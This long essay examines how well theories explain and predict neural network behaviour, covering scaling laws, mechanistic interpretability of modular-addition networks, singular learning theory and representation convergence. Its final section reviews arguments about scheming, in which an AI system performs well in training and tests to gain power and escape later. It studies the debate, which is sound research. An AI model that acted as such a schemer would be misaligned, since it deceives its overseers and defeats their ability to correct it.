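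According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, Hempel agreed that supporting such what-if claims is a mark of a law, but he wouldn't define laws that way because he thought the claims raised notorious difficulties. He also required laws to be general, which ruled out summaries of a finite list of cases, and he wanted laws not to refer to particular things.

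A fitted scaling law partly passes the generality test. It covers networks that nobody has trained, so it is more than a summary of the measured losses. But its constants are specific to one collection of text, one architecture and one way of training. That needn't disqualify it, since Kepler's laws originally described planets orbiting one star. The claim that loss falls as a power law applies much more widely, but it doesn't predict any particular loss.

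Scaling laws have a mixed record on what-if claims. Hoffmann and colleagues used their law to predict what would happen if a smaller network were trained on more text, and Chinchilla's success supported the prediction. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 law led to a bad answer to a similar question. Its relation between compute and the best network size held for their own runs, but it would have been different if they had shortened the warm-up for small networks. To that extent the relation was an accident, like the gold sphere.

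Scaling laws do worst on the third mark, having a place in a wider theory. Kepler's laws gained such a place when Newton derived them from gravity, but the candidate derivations of scaling laws don't yet form such a theory. METR's trend in time horizons is even further from being a law. Nobody can intervene on the date, and we can't tell from the trend what would happen if investment in AI fell by half.

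### Causes and mechanisms

Many later philosophers dealt with the flagpole by appealing to causes. Shortening the pole shortens the shadow, but changing the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole. In James Woodward's interventionist account, one quantity helps to explain another if changing the first, while holding other influences fixed, would change the second. The relation has to hold only under some range of changes, so it doesn't have to be a universal law.

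Explanations can then be better or worse. Hitchcock and Woodward, in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, contrast Newton's explanation of the tides with the statement that a car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal. The statement about the pedal is still an explanation, but a shallow one, because pressing the pedal doesn't accelerate a car with an empty tank. A deeper explanation, such as Newton's, holds under a wider range of changes.

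To explain a network's output in this way, a researcher would find out what changes it. Suppose an image network labels a photograph of a husky "wolf". If replacing the snowy background with grass changes the label to "dog", but replacing the husky's collar doesn't, then the snow is part of the explanation, and the researcher doesn't need a law about huskies to show this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), Michael Strevens still treats an explanation as a deduction, but its steps must follow the causes and it must contain no unnecessary premises. To explain why a window shattered, we can leave out whatever affected only the shape of the pieces. To explain why a training run on a parabola diverged, we would keep the learning rate and the curvature but drop the exact starting value, since the run would diverge from any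 value except zero.

Mechanistic accounts require more detail, namely the parts involved, what each one does and how they work together. A drug trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing this mechanism. The philosopher Carl Craver calls even the Hodgkin–Huxley model of nerve impulses a "mechanism sketch", because it gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying how molecules open and close them. His critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

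According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Craver also separates explanatory models from "phenomenal" ones, which describe a phenomenon without identifying what produces it. In an explanatory model, at least some variables must correspond to real components of the system. A scaling law is a phenomenal model by this standard, because it relates the loss to the number of parameters without describing what any parameter does.

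Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such components inside networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a natural science with an unusual subject. Networks are artificial, purely mathematical objects with exactly known parameters, yet researchers study them by observation and experiment, as biologists study animals.

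Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can match a network. One program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another calculates 100 × 101/2. Both give 5,050, so each is "behaviourally faithful" to the other. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" only if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network. This distinction is useful for prediction because two procedures that agree on every input tested so far may disagree on the next one.

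The approach rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the procedures that networks learn when they generalise. Even if that is true, a detailed mechanism may not lead to higher-level explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that people mostly use networks as parts of larger systems, which may combine several networks with other software, so explaining one network may not explain what the system does.

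*Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, makes the more basic complaint that most work in mechanistic interpretability is "fundamentally descriptive", because researchers usually study one network at one moment and rarely ask why training produced what they found. Its example is neurons that respond to a single recognisable concept. Correct descriptions of these neurons led people to overestimate their importance to how networks work. Later studies found that the neurons could harm performance and were left over from early training.

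### Unification and idealised models

Other philosophers think that explaining means showing that many different facts follow from a few patterns of reasoning. The best-known version, Philip Kitcher's, still relies on deduction. Newton's theory does well by this standard because the same reasoning covers falling apples, planets and tides. For networks, the best example so far is probably the argument from symmetry, which gives a conserved quantity for each of linear layers, ReLU units and attention layers.

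Hoffmann and colleagues summarised more than 400 training runs with a scaling law that has five constants, which might seem to be unification too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding is closely related to compression, but point out that a zip file doesn't obviously help anyone understand the original. A scaling law is much easier to understand than a zip file, but it connects the losses of networks only with one another.

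Theorists who solve simplified networks can say exactly why those networks behave as they do, but not whether an ordinary network behaves that way for the same reason. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, calls this kind of explanation "how-possibly". One of his examples is the theorem that a neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like. The theorem shows that a network could represent the function it needs, but not that training will find it.

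To turn a how-possibly explanation into an account of what actually happens, theorists have to relax its false assumptions or check that they barely affect the result. Damian and colleagues did some of this for the edge of stability when they tested their theorem's assumptions on real networks. Scaling laws have several how-possibly explanations, such as those based on the dimension of the data or on separate skills, but no agreed account of what actually happens.

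Räz doesn't regard idealisation as a flaw in itself. An explanation has to be true enough to be about the real network and simple enough for people to grasp, and the two requirements conflict. The complete history of a network's output, including all its training data and every update, would be true but far too long to understand.

He also recommends stating which part of machine learning we want to explain and which parts we use to explain it. Suppose a bank's program refuses someone a loan. One explanation is that the program would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned more. This explanation takes the program for granted, but the applicant may want to know why the bank used that program and not another.

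### Can a list of parameters explain an output?

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argued in 2021 that the standard accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as well as they do to anything else, because a very complicated explanation is still an explanation. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", they would list all the network's parameters and connections, along with the photograph's pixel values, and deduce the label from them.

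Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), gives several reasons why this fails. The best is that a list of parameters is a long list of particular facts about one network, which Hempel would not count as a law. The deduction would have the right form if we instead treated the general rules of calculation as the laws and the parameters as facts about the particular case.

A complete calculation of this kind still wouldn't be a good explanation. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that one is always available and perfectly accurate, but that we learn no general principles from it. Räz concludes more generally that fitting an argument into Hempel's model proves little, since many poor explanations also fit.

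Páez's other objections are less convincing. He argues that nobody can verify which parameters produced an output, because many parameter settings give equivalent networks. But that only means the training data don't determine the parameters, and anyone with the network's file can still read them.

Páez also argues that causal accounts apply to networks only by analogy, because the nodes pass numbers and not physical quantities such as energy. This is a fair objection to Wesley Salmon's account, which defines causes in terms of physical processes, but not to Woodward's, since a researcher can change a number inside a network and observe the effect on the output. Páez himself considers an account based on what-if claims more natural for networks.

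He proposes that we stop asking for explanations and ask instead whether people understand the system. He measures understanding by what people can do with the system, such as predicting the effects of a change or fixing a fault. By that standard, a developer who uses a scaling law to choose a network's size understands something about training, even if the law explains nothing.

### Explaining a puzzle with prime numbers

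An explanation can also be accurate but worthless. Jeffares and van der Schaar deliberately constructed one for two puzzles, double descent and grokking. In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones until much later in training, when it suddenly improves. They rounded the parameters of some networks to whole numbers, counted the primes and found that the count closely followed test performance in both cases. They also suggested a mechanism, in which hidden patterns in the data favour prime numbers.

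This joke makes a serious point about what they call "narrow ad hoc hypotheses", which people fit to a puzzle afterwards and which have no reliable consequences elsewhere. An interventionist could reject the prime-number explanation without new data. Doubling the parameters leading into a ReLU unit and halving those leading out usually changes the number of primes but leaves every output the same, so their number makes no difference to performance.

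Jeffares and van der Schaar think too much research treats surprising phenomena as isolated puzzles. They argue that double descent and grokking rarely appear in practical training, so explaining them has little value in itself. In their view, a puzzle is worth studying if it leads researchers to revise a broad theory, as double descent did for the idea that larger models must eventually overfit. The edge of stability fits this advice well because it appears in ordinary networks and led theorists to revise the standard account of which learning rates are safe.

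They discuss the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful, and reply that researchers and funders already make such guesses and do better than chance. That is reasonable advice about what to study, but it doesn't settle what counts as an explanation. A correct account of grokking would still be an explanation even if no engineer ever needed it.

### Which regularities explain

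Some of these disagreements disappear once people say what kind of explanation they want. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, classifies explanations by level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and how far they generalise. It applies the scheme to grokking and to in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Temporal scope matters because in-context learning can be confined to an early stage of training, according to evidence cited in *Position*. An explanation of how a half-trained network performs a task may therefore be wrong about the same network once training is complete.

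The plateau in sharpness and the scaling laws come out differently under each account:

| Account | Does a scaling law explain a network's loss? | Does the theory of oscillations explain the plateau at 2/η? |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Only if the fitted formula counts as a law | Yes, given that sharpness rises |
| Interventionist | Yes, for the effects of size and text within the tested range | Yes |
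| Mechanistic | No | Yes, if feedback between two quantities counts as a mechanism |
| Unification | Slightly, since one formula covers many runs | Yes, since one argument covers many architectures |
| Idealised models | No, because there is no model behind the formula | Largely, since researchers have tested the model on real networks |

The interventionist answer seems the most sensible one for scaling laws. Changing the number of parameters changes the loss by roughly the amount the formula gives, so a scaling law does more than describe past runs. But the explanation it provides is shallow, like the one about Mary and the pedal. It can explain why one network has a lower loss than another, but not why the loss follows a power law.

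We can make predictions without settling which account of explanation is right. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, although it neither causes nor explains the storm, and a surveyor can safely deduce a flagpole's height from its shadow. Scaling laws, the plateau and even the trend in time horizons can likewise support predictions.

An explanation becomes valuable when conditions change. Someone who knows that a barometer responds to air pressure won't take a falling reading in a climbing aeroplane as a sign of bad weather. A developer who has only a fitted scaling law can trust it as long as the next run resembles the earlier ones in every way that matters, but has to guess which ways matter.

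## Can theory predict what a network learns internally?

A developer who knew what procedure a network had learned could work out the conditions under which it should fail, instead of guessing them. For most networks, nobody knows the procedure. The best-understood exceptions are small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. Researchers discovered how such a network adds by examining its internal computations after training, and theorists later derived why training leads to that method.

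### A network that adds by rotating

For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 training steps. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed improvement, called grokking, in 2022.

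The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. To add two angles, the network uses an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle for one hour. The sine has a similar identity. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

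On a single dial with 113 hours, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network solves this by combining five dials, on which one hour is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. On the first dial, an answer that is 8 too high lands almost in the right place and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. If all five dials count equally, that wrong answer's average score is only 0.28.

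Correct answers alone couldn't have shown any of this. Nanda and colleagues looked inside the network and found that activity in every part of it rose and fell regularly as the input numbers changed. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The most convincing evidence came from removing parts of the network's activity. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting the sines and cosines of the five frequencies from the hidden layer raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

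Once the researchers knew the network's final method, they could trace how it developed during training. For about the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 steps it gradually built the five dials, although its answers to new sums hardly improved. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums jumped. Networks trained without weight decay or some other regularisation did not grok.

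The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause. But the researchers could measure the build-up only because they already knew which five frequencies the network would end up using, and they acknowledge that they can't predict when the jump will come. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applied a method from physics that compares systems of different sizes to distinguish true transitions, such as freezing, from smooth changes. Its results strongly favour a transition, which is compatible with a slow build-up inside each network, since water also cools gradually before it freezes.

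### Why training finds the dials

Other methods would fit the same sums. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explained why training produces this one, using a general principle about weight decay. If the decay is very weak, the solution with the lowest loss, including the weight decay penalty, is the one with the largest margin for the size of its parameters. The margin is the smallest amount, across all the sums, by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer.

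For a simplified network, they proved that when the margin is as large as possible, each hidden unit uses exactly one frequency. A unit has three lists of parameters, one for each input number and one for the output. At each frequency, its contribution to the margin (averaged over sums and wrong answers) depends on the product of the three lists' strengths. Suppose that a unit with all its strength at one frequency contributes 1. If it splits its strength equally between two frequencies, keeping the same sum of squares, each strength is divided by √2. The contribution becomes

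2 × (1/√2)³ ≈ 0.71

so splitting wastes nearly a third of what the unit could do.

They also proved that the whole network uses every available frequency. A 113-hour clock has 56 of them. If all 56 count equally, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, so the gap between the correct answer and each wrong answer is the same.

The proof needs several auxiliary assumptions:

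- The network has one hidden layer, with at least 448 units for a 113-hour clock, and each unit squares its input.
- The training data include every possible sum.
- The weight decay uses a particular measure of parameter size and is vanishingly weak.
- Training reaches the best possible solution.

The theorem can't explain grokking because no sums are held out for testing. Its main conclusion holds approximately under other conditions. When Morwani and colleagues trained a network with ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, most units had about 90% of their power at one frequency. The second conclusion is less robust, since Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that simple networks without attention learn all the frequencies while transformers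 learn far fewer, and that different hyperparameters can lead to different mechanisms.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) derived the order in which the frequencies appear. They assumed that the parameters start very close to zero, so every hidden unit is at first dormant, with almost no effect on the output. Each dormant unit grows at a rate that depends on how well its output matches the network's remaining error. The first unit to become large removes part of that error, and the growth of the others then depends on what is left. The loss falls in steps, as it does in the deep linear network that learned about robins and trout.

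For modular addition, each step adds one frequency, starting with the strongest. A frequency's strength is how much of it is present in the numbers that encode the inputs. In one experiment with a 20-hour clock, the encoding consisted of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the loss closely followed the calculated curve. The theory also gives a minimum waiting time inversely proportional to the cube of the strength, so halving a frequency's strength makes the minimum wait eight times as long, other things being equal.

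These calculations are less informative about the encoding that researchers normally use, in which each number has its own input. All frequencies then have the same strength, so the theory doesn't rank them, and their order depends on the random starting parameters. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies that emerge from a random start to a "lottery ticket mechanism", a term that usually means that some parts of a network happen to start with favourable values. Kunin and colleagues also assume that the network uses squared units, that training steps are infinitely small, and that all the units for one frequency become active together. Their proof that the method gives the true path of training covers only a still simpler kind of network.

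Nanda and colleagues published the rotation method before either derivation appeared, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain it. Both derivations therefore explain the method after the fact. The order of learning and the exact size of the margin are better evidence for the theories, because nobody had measured them beforehand. But it is much easier to prove that hidden units will use single frequencies after someone has seen this in a network.

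Small changes to the task can also leave theory unable to predict what the network learns. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that other operations in clock arithmetic are harder to analyse exactly, because some have no known algorithm to look for. Language models seem to use similar frequencies for arithmetic, according to work that Kunin and colleagues cite. But *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) says it is still hard to explain theoretically how they and other transformers do addition in clock arithmetic.

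### Singular learning theory

Theorists would make little progress with language models if they needed a new proof for every task. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is much more general. It describes Bayesian learning, which gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability based on how well it fits the data, instead of choosing one setting. A region of similar settings can have a high total probability because the settings fit very well or because there are many of them.

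The theory measures the second advantage with the learning coefficient, λ (lambda). Some parameter settings near those of a trained network have a loss within a small amount ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Halving ε divides the volume by 32 if λ is 5, and by about 10¹⁵ if λ is 50. A solution with a large λ needs its parameters set precisely, and theorists call it more complex. In classical statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be much smaller because many changes to the parameters barely affect the output.

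With n training examples, settings with much more than about 1/n of extra loss have very little probability. The useful volume is therefore proportional to n^(−λ), and the quality of the fit multiplies it by e^(−nL), where L is the loss. Taking the negative logarithm of the product gives the region's free energy:

F(n) ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 5, and a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.08 and λ = 50:

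| Number of examples | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,046 | 1,261 |
| 22,500 | 2,300 | 2,301 |
| 50,000 | 5,054 | 4,541 |

The simple solution is more probable up to about 22,500 examples, and the complex one is more probable after that. The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. With 22,000 examples, the simple solution is about 20,000 times as probable as the complex one. With 23,000, the complex solution is about 3,000 times as probable as the simple one. But the formula leaves out smaller terms, and if those differed by 10 between the two solutions, the switch would move by about 550 examples.

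When two solutions have the same loss, λ determines which one is preferred, as *Patterning* (2026) points out. The theory is therefore an attractive account of grokking, in which the memorised answers and the rotation method both fit the training sums almost perfectly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as selection between regions with nearly equal loss.

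To estimate λ for a real network, researchers disturb its trained parameters at random, while a restoring force keeps them from moving too far, and record how much the loss rises. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate used for transformers as

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the disturbed networks − loss of the trained network)

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours settings with a low loss. For a loss shaped like a parabola, each parameter adds ½ to the estimate, as it should.

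Researchers have applied this estimate to increasingly large networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes how changes in the estimate during training mark stages of learning in small transformers. When applied to separate parts of a network, a version of the estimate can distinguish attention heads with different roles, in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. Other researchers have used the estimate and related methods on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on a reward model (a network that scores other models' answers) with 9 billion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the estimate can distinguish networks trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar.

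The results for large models are harder to interpret. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory*, earlier work at that scale had no independently known mechanism to compare its results with and no standard for how far the disturbances may move the parameters. It also had not separated λ from Fisher information, an older measure of how much each parameter matters. Calculating λ from theory is difficult even for small networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an existing formula sometimes gives a result far from the known value.

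A more basic objection is that gradient descent isn't Bayesian learning. It follows one path from one starting point and may end in a region with very little probability. The free energy depends on the number of examples but not on the learning rate or the number of steps. In the clock experiment the training sums never changed, so the formula gives the same free energies at step 1,000 as at step 10,000. The formula may show which solution is more probable, but not whether or when gradient descent will reach it.

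Supporters can reply that λ describes the shape of the loss around the trained parameters, and gradient descent moves over that same loss. Edmund Lau and colleagues extended the definition of λ from the best possible solution to any local minimum, which is closer to what training finds. The noise from small batches also makes ordinary training a little like random sampling. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked without this noise, because every step used all the training sums. The random-guessing experiment that Wilson cites is better support, because it suggests that the volume of a region matters even without gradient descent.

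These are good reasons to use λ as a measurement, but they don't justify using free energy to predict what a particular training run will find. λ is also only one number, and two quite different procedures could have the same λ. In 2023, Hoogland expected mechanistic interpretability to become grounded in singular learning theory. So far, researchers have mostly used the theory to study networks they have already trained.

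### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If all capable networks ended up with the same internal representations, theorists might be able to derive those representations from the data without following the course of training. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some train on images and others on text. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis."

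*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) re-examined the evidence using 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of networks, each an image network and a language model. A network turns each picture or caption into a list of numbers, so researchers can see which items it places close together. One measure is the share of a picture's ten nearest neighbours in the image network that are also neighbours of its caption in the language model. Unrelated networks would agree on about 1% of neighbours by chance. Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among the 1,024 items.

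Gröger and colleagues found two faults in the usual comparisons. On the whole-pattern measures, unrelated lists of numbers look similar if they are long compared with the number of items, so wider networks get higher scores. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by chance. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and searched for the best match each time. They then counted only the similarity that exceeded about 95% of the shuffled scores.

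After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard whole-pattern measure, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances between those items or on their overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that convergence is only local. For each network, the researchers connected all 1,024 items in a tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also tended to grow with capability. They then gave less credit to links whose lengths differed, so that a 10% mismatch kept only 37% of the credit. Both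 the tree measure and the neighbour measure fell by more than 60%, and the growth with capability weakened as they made this requirement stricter.

You et al. make a good case that the earlier comparison mixed up two questions: how far apart the items are, and whether the measure uses distances at all. But their tree isn't a purely global measure. A shortest tree always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local.

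Similarity of this kind supports the modest prediction that a capable new image network will group pictures somewhat as language models group their captions. Nobody has derived this prediction from theory, and Gröger and colleagues call the reason for local convergence "the key open question". We also can't infer from similarity what procedure a network uses. For example, two networks can learn clock arithmetic by different mechanisms.

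### Why features are harder to predict than loss

Researchers can calculate a network's loss from its outputs and the correct answers, but they have no agreed way to list its features. Kunin and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability has no theoretical framework that formally defines features and predicts when they will emerge. Their own paper defines a feature differently in each setting, as a frequency in modular addition, a component of the singular value decomposition in a linear network, and a main direction of variation in the data for a simple form of attention.

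A linear network shows why the definition matters. We can mix its hidden units in the first layer and undo the mixing in the second without changing any output, even though some mixtures would give each unit a clear meaning and others wouldn't. Kunin and colleagues therefore had to stop treating single units as the basic parts of a linear network. In a nonlinear network, such mixing usually changes the output, so single units may mean more. Most units in the clock network did have one frequency each. But if a language model represents more features than it has units, as in superposition, the features can't each have their own unit.

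Predictions about features therefore have trouble with the first of the five tests, measurable quantities. Suppose a theorist predicts that a language model will learn a feature for sarcasm. One researcher might look for a single unit that responds to sarcastic sentences, another for a direction in a hidden layer, and a third for any part whose removal makes the model take sarcasm literally. All three could examine the same model correctly and still disagree about whether the prediction was right.

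The other difficulty is the data. The complete data for clock arithmetic fit in a table with a simple symmetry, since adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the answer unchanged. Both derivations rely on Fourier analysis, the mathematics of frequencies, which is suited to this symmetry. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for a large collection of text. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", and several researchers have called for a theory of data.

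The two exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues measured are little help in predicting a network's features, because features depend on what the text contains. If the English and Finnish versions of Wikipedia had the same two exponents, the loss should fall at the same rate for both. But only the network trained on the Finnish text would have to learn to use about fifteen grammatical cases.

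## Can the conduct of advanced AI be deduced from what is known about training?

Some arguments about advanced AI go from facts about training, such as which behaviour it rewards, to claims about what an AI system will want, without addressing what the network learns internally. The best-known example concerns scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) puts the chance that scheming arises spontaneously in future AI systems at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Neither estimate is based on a count of observed cases, which would be difficult to make because a successful schemer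 behaves well in tests.

### The counting argument

According to Carlsmith, scheming has three requirements. The model must understand that it is in training and what the training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, the period over which training rewards its actions. And it must expect that scoring well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AI systems.

Training doesn't directly reward caring about anything beyond the episode. Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. If each update depends only on that day's reward, training favours taking the 1. Carlsmith reports that simple agents learned to take the 1 when researchers trained them with a basic form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). But this deduction covers only what training rewards. A model rewarded for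 collecting gold coins within ten minutes could still learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal may produce the same behaviour during those ten minutes.

The counting argument rests on how many different goals would lead a model to score highly in training. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting coins during the episode, getting the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes along with collecting coins. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, including paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as collecting coins now helps it gain power later. Many more high-scoring goals therefore lead to scheming than don't, so if training is equally likely to produce any of them, it will probably produce a schemer.

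Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but factories still build cars. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps of selection against scheming goals would cancel that advantage, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps.

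He is persuaded by the version he calls the hazy counting argument. According to this argument, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is strong reason to think training avoids it. He admits the argument is "unprincipled and informal".

### Would networks also fail to generalise?

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks never generalise. Of the many functions that fit the training data, very few are also right about new examples, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a network that fails on new examples.

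They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits all the training examples can give any answer to the other 99,999,008 pairs. One of these functions picked at random would get about 0.005% of the new sums right, but real networks trained on this problem do generalise.

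Training can also reach bad solutions, as the networks that fitted random labels showed. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were usually close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training found a solution with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

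Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole disc. The question has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord. Similarly, we can infer little about a trained model from the claim that most goals lead to scheming until we specify how training selects among goals.

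One commenter objected that goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny fraction of almost any list of possible goals. The post's author replied that very few of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs quite easily. The reply shows that a small fraction needn't mean a small probability, but it doesn't show that training selects safe goals as easily as evolution selects legs.

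### Counting parameter settings

Other critics of the essay said that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training chooses parameters, and many settings of the parameters can give the same function. The comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* illustrate this with programs of 1,000 bits. If a general rule for addition takes 50 bits, the other 950 can hold anything, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs contain the rule. If memorising the training examples takes 300 bits, only 2⁷⁰⁰ programs contain the memorised list, even including every possible way of answering new questions, which is fewer by a factor of 2²⁵⁰.

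This correction fits the random-guessing experiment that Wilson cites, and it suggests that a counting argument can be sound if it counts the right things. Applying such an argument to scheming would require comparing the number of parameter settings that produce schemers with the number that produce other high-scoring models, and nobody knows how to do this.

One commenter argued that this comparison also favors schemers, because a goal that can be anything takes fewer bits to specify than the goal of being helpful. Carlsmith thinks the difference is small, since any advanced model will need to represent concepts such as honesty and human values anyway. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, such as working out that good performance serves its long-term goal and looking for chances to escape. He guesses that the burden of this reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

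Carlsmith had a different answer to the example of addition. Success on new sums is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes networks generalise also makes them unlikely to scheme, and it isn't clear what that property would be. A schemer would pursue the same goal in training and afterwards, so in that sense it would generalise well. It would also do well on new test questions of a familiar kind. The success of ordinary learning therefore rules out the strict counting argument as a general method, but it doesn't show how likely scheming is.

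Another commenter described a simpler experiment that gives evidence for both sides. In 2023, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand edge, and the network learned to go right instead of going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the network learned to go to the coin. Training can therefore produce the wrong goal when the data fit more than one goal, but a small amount of extra data may correct the mistake. That remedy works only if the wrong goal leads to worse scores, and a schemer that understood the game would score well by collecting the coin wherever it was.

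### The premise about inductive bias

Both sides need a premise about inductive bias, or which solutions training tends to favour. The hazy counting argument works only if training doesn't strongly favour other solutions over schemers, while Belrose and Pope's estimate of a 0.1% probability of scheming depends on training strongly disfavouring schemers. Showing that a counting argument is invalid removes a reason to expect scheming but doesn't by itself show that scheming is improbable.

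One reason Belrose and Pope briefly give for their premise is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which could not easily carry out the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. This is less reassuring when a language model writes out its reasoning, because it can read its earlier steps and continue from them, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of the chain.

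They also point out that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. Kernel theory supports a bias of this kind in linearised networks. But to apply it here, we would need to know which changes count as small for the trained network. Adding the word "not" to a request is a small change to the text, but a useful language model has to respond very differently.

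The other theories of training don't supply the premise either. Singular learning theory can describe the volume of parameter settings around an existing network, but researchers would need a schemer to measure. Researchers can calculate the order in which deep linear networks learn the components of their training data, but nobody knows how to express a desire for power as one of those components. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity in this area are often "problematically vague". Belrose wrote in a later discussion that she was still researching the sense in which networks are biased toward simple functions.

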